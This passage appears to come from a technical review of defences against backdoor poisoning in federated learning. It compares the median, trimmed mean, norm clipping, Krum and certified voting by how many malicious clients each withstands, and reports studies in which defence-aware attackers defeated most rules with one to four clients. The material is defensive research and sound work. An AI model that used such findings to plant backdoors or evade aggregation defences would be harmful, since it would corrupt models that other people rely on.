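Suppose seven honest clients change a parameter by −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and three malicious clients change it by 5. The plain average is 1.49 and the median is 0.05. A trimmed mean that discards three values at each end gives 0.075. If it discards only two at each end, one of the 5s remains and the result is 0.87. With six malicious clients and four honest ones, the median would be 5 and the plain average about 3.

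The median has a breakdown point of one half, because it lies between the smallest and largest honest values as long as honest clients are a majority. The trimmed mean breaks down at β, which the server has to choose in advance.

Norm clipping works differently. The server sets a maximum length M and shortens any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M)}$$

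It then averages the updates as usual. A fraction ρ of malicious clients can move the average by at most ρM, a limit that grows linearly with ρ and has no threshold at one half.

The next table compares the rules for a very large number of clients. Honest changes to one parameter are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, every malicious client sends +3, and clipping limits each change to 1. The correct result is 0.

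| Malicious fraction | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean, β = 20% | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 0.97 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| 49% | 1.47 | 2.06 | 1.78 | 0.49 |
| 51% | 1.53 | 3.00 | 1.87 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 1.80 | 3.00 | 2.27 | 0.60 |

The median moves slowly at first, then faster, and reaches the full malicious value at about ρ = 50%, beyond which it does worse than the plain average. The trimmed mean shows no visible jump at its breakdown point of 20%, because +3 is not an extreme value. If the malicious clients sent +100, the trimmed mean would still be 0.42 at ρ = 20% but about 17 at ρ = 30%.

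If honest clients left the parameter unchanged, the median would be exactly 0 when the malicious fraction was below one half and exactly 3 when it was above. A backdoor that used only such parameters would face a true step at one half, regardless of the number of clients. The step would come from how the server computes the median and would not require a second stable state in the model.

The proven guarantees for training as a whole are weaker than the breakdown point suggests. The median theorem of Yin and colleagues requires the malicious fraction to stay below one half by a margin that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of machines. Even with no malicious machines, this condition can hold only with more than four machines per parameter. No federation that trains millions of parameters has close to that many machines, so the theorem does not cover the networks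 in most backdoor experiments.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping with one attacker among the 30 clients in every round. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task, while a limit of 5 did not stop it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Two attackers at a limit of 3 can move the average by 6/30, or 0.20, which is more than the 5/30, or 0.17, that one attacker can move it at a limit of 5. If only the total movement mattered, a second attacker would defeat the limit of 3, and the critical fraction at that limit would lie between 3.3% and 6.7% of the round's clients. In the digit experiment by Lycklama and colleagues, backdoor success under a limit also rose at a malicious fraction well below one half.

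Clipping can also leave a backdoor partly working. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping with a limit of 10 reduced backdoor accuracy to between 60% and 70% on three tasks using Reddit comments. Adding a little random noise lowered two of these figures by about 5 percentage points each.

### Krum and its condition

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which selects one client's update and discards the rest. The server first sets m, the number of malicious clients to withstand. For each of the n updates, it adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest other updates. It then applies the update with the smallest total to the model.

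Krum's guarantee requires n > 2m + 2, where n is the number of clients and m the number of malicious ones. The guarantee therefore covers at most three malicious clients out of ten (30%), eight out of 20 (40%), or 48 out of 100 (48%). The guaranteed fraction approaches one half only as the number of clients grows. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves that Krum with a small change to its scoring withstands any minority, which means up to four malicious clients out of ten or nine out of 20.

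A simplified case shows why the majority matters. Suppose each update has its own random variation, so that any two honest updates are a squared distance of 2 apart. Malicious updates share an extra step of length D towards the backdoor, so they are also a squared distance of 2 from one another but 2 + D² from honest ones. With ten clients and m = 3, each update's score is the sum of five of these squared distances.

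| Malicious clients out of 10 | Score of an honest update | Score of a malicious update | Krum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 + 3D² | Honest |
| 4 | 10 | 10 + 2D² | Honest |
| 5 | 10 + D² | 10 + D² | Tie |
| 6 | 10 + 2D² | 10 | Malicious |

The switch happens at one half however small D is, and above that fraction a malicious update replaces the whole average. But real distances vary. If D is small compared with that variation, Krum chooses almost at random and selects a malicious update in roughly a fraction ρ of the rounds. The total influence of malicious updates would then be about the same as under plain averaging, with no threshold at one half.

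Krum's guarantee also requires honest updates to agree closely. With ten clients and m = 3, the average honest update must be more than nine times as long as the typical distance of an honest update from that average. Updates nearly at right angles to one another, like those in the Stack Overflow experiment, are far from meeting this condition.

Uneven data can also undermine the assumption that malicious updates are outliers. *FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) argues that majority-based defences work only when clients' data are alike and few clients are malicious.

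### Protection weakens before one half

No rule can protect the average equally well at every fraction below its breakdown point. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure protection by a coefficient κ. A rule has coefficient κ if, whatever f malicious clients out of n send,

$$\lVert \text{result} - \text{honest mean} \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \kappa \times \text{variance of the honest updates}$$

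They prove that this is possible only when n > 2f, and that κ is then at least

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

The proof uses two situations that the server cannot tell apart. Suppose seven of ten clients send 0 and three send 1. If the three are malicious, the honest updates are all 0, so their variance is zero and the rule must return 0. But the malicious clients could instead be three of those that sent 0. The honest updates would then be four 0s and three 1s, with a mean of 3/7 and a variance of 12/49. The server receives the same ten numbers, so it returns 0 again. The squared error is 9/49, or 0.75 times the variance.

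The table compares this lower limit for ten clients with the best guarantees proved for three rules. Smaller numbers mean better protection. The guarantees for the trimmed mean and the median come from Allouah and colleagues, and the one for a modified Krum comes from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

| Malicious clients out of 10 | Lower limit for any rule | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
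|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 36 | 36 | 17.5 |
| 5 | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The lower limit rises sixteenfold as the number of malicious clients goes from one to four. With four, even the best possible rule can be wrong by about 1.4 standard deviations of the honest updates. The guarantees are much looser than the limit, and the true worst case may be better than the guaranteed one. For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues prove that the coefficient is at least 0.8 with one malicious client and 2 with four. Krum does badly even against a single attacker because one client's update is a poor substitute for the average of all honest updates.

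In terms of the malicious fraction ρ, the lower limit is ρ/(1 − 2ρ). It is 2 at ρ = 0.4 and 24.5 at ρ = 0.49, and it grows without bound as ρ approaches one half, so one half is a critical point for what a rule can guarantee. The limit does not depend on the number of clients, so adding clients does not make it rise more steeply.

The coefficient alone does not determine attack success. It multiplies the variance of the honest updates, so the same malicious fraction can do more damage when clients' data differ more. It also combines errors in all directions, while a backdoor may need only a small error in one direction, repeated every round. Attack success could therefore become high with well under half of clients malicious, without violating any of these guarantees.

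### A measured threshold at one half

Zhao and colleagues repeated their question-answering experiments with three defences: Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL. FreqFed looks for poisoned updates by analysing their frequency components. In FoundationFL, the server generates synthetic updates and combines them with the clients' updates using a robust rule such as the median.

Krum and FreqFed kept attack success close to zero whenever fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, and they lowered clean accuracy by 1% to 2% on average. Under FoundationFL, attack success rose gradually as that fraction grew, as it did without a defence. Above one half, attack success was high under all three defences.

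Under plain averaging, attack success already exceeded 60% at ρ = 0.4, so Krum and FreqFed moved the rise in attack success to a higher malicious fraction and probably made it steeper. Its exact steepness is unclear because, with ten clients, the nearest settings on either side of one half are 0.4 and 0.6. Krum also appears to have resisted the attack with four affected clients, one more than its guarantee covers.

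The result also suggests that Krum could distinguish the two groups of clients. If it had chosen almost at random, affected clients' updates would have made up about 40% of those selected at ρ = 0.4, and attack success should have been similar to plain averaging's. The near-zero success when fewer than half of clients were affected does not fit Zhao and colleagues' claim that updates trained on thinly spread poison look normal during aggregation, though the claim may hold when most clients are affected.

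FoundationFL's gradual failure is less surprising than it looks because the defence can use the median, which in the earlier example had already moved by about one standard deviation at ρ = 40%. The synthetic updates may also have changed where the majority lay.

When a federation samples clients at random, malicious clients can form a majority of the sample by chance, as calculated earlier, which would make a threshold at one half less sharp. No published experiment that varies the malicious fraction seems to have tested this for backdoors.

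### Certified numbers of malicious clients

Certified defences come with a proof that a particular prediction cannot change unless more than a certain number of clients are malicious. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), the server trains many models, each with a random group of k out of n clients, and the models vote on every test input. A malicious client can influence only the models whose groups include it.

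Let δ be the share of groups that contain at least one of m malicious clients:

$$\delta = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

In the worst case, all of these models switch their votes from the leading answer to the runner-up. The leader then loses δ and the runner-up gains δ, so the prediction is safe if the original gap between them exceeds 2δ. For 100 clients in groups of ten:

| Malicious clients | Groups affected, δ | Gap needed |
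|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | More than 20 points |
| 3 | 27% | More than 55 points |
| 6 | 48% | More than 96 points |
| 7 | 53% | Impossible |

If honestly trained models would vote 80% to 20% for the correct answer, the 60-point gap is enough to certify the prediction against three malicious clients. A unanimous vote is certified against six. If each group had only one client, a unanimous vote would be certified against 49, just under half of the clients, but models trained on only one client's data would probably be less accurate and agree less often.

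The certified number of malicious clients differs between test inputs. To rule out a backdoor, the certificate has to apply to the input with the trigger added. As the number of malicious clients grows, more triggered inputs lose their certificate, so the share that remains certified falls in steps. Training a model for every possible group is impractical, since 100 clients form about 17 trillion groups of ten. *FLCert* (2022), a similar voting defence, can use statistical bounds on the vote shares instead of their exact values.

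CRFL, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a different kind of certified defence. As Nguyen and colleagues note, it relies on clipping and random noise. Clipping limits how far attackers can move the model, and the noise makes predictions unlikely to depend on small movements. The certificate no longer applies when attackers could move the model too far for the noise to have this effect.

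A certified number is only a lower bound on the number of malicious clients an attack needs. The voting proof assumes that one malicious client fully controls every model it helps to train and that all those models give the same wrong answer. An attacker who only poisons data may achieve much less. In the trivia experiment, one affected client in ten produced almost no successful attacks, but the proof would treat such a model as controlled by the attacker. Attack success may therefore stay low well beyond the certified number of malicious clients.

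### Defences that fail with a few clients

The main objection to a threshold at one half is that it may exist only for attackers who ignore the defence. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, using attacks designed for each defence. They assumed a worst-case attacker who knows the server's rule and sees every honest update before sending malicious ones. All seven defences failed with one to four malicious clients.

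The team then added a second step to six of the defences, in which the server fine-tunes the averaged model on 2,000 of its own clean images. This is 4% of the training data, slightly less than one client holds. Fine-tuning is meant to remove weakly planted backdoors, while the aggregation rule deals with updates that differ strongly from the honest ones. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated each defence and the attack success rate at that number. Where eight were not enough, it gives the rate with eight.

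| Aggregation rule | Clients needed, rule alone | Attack success | Clients needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97% | More than 8 | 27% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90% | 4 | 68% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 85% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 94% |
| FLAME | 2 | 56% | More than 8 | 14% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99% | More than 8 | 36% |

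(Median of means averages the clients in random groups and takes the median of the group averages. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates that score best on three measures of distance. The seventh defence, fine-tuning alone, failed with one malicious client.)

Krum's condition allows for eight malicious clients out of 20, yet one was enough for the attack to succeed. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that honest clients agree closely and limits how far the selected update strays from the honest direction, but does not rule out a backdoor in that update. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, the affected clients were honest and did not try to evade Krum. The same rule can therefore have a critical fraction near one half for accidental poisoning and below 5% for an attacker who knows the defence.

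The table locates each threshold only roughly. Every minimum number of malicious clients that Fenaux and colleagues report is 1, 2, 4 or 8, which suggests they tested only those numbers. If so, the threshold for Multi-Metrics lies between 10% and 20%. Without any defence, one malicious client achieved 99.6% attack success, so the undefended curve rises entirely below 5%.

Three of the six combinations withstood eight malicious clients, and also did so on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data and on MNIST, with backdoor success rates between 12% and 38%. On MNIST, FLAME alone did not fail until there were eight malicious clients. The team appears to count a defence as broken when success exceeds 50%, so the backdoor still sometimes worked against undefeated combinations. The protection also lowered clean accuracy on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data to between 75% and 80%, compared with 83% to 85% without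 a defence.

These combinations may still have a critical fraction of malicious clients, but the tests stopped at 40% without reaching one. The combinations also depend on the server having clean data that resemble the clients' data. There is no proof that they would withstand every attack, and Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some combination could.
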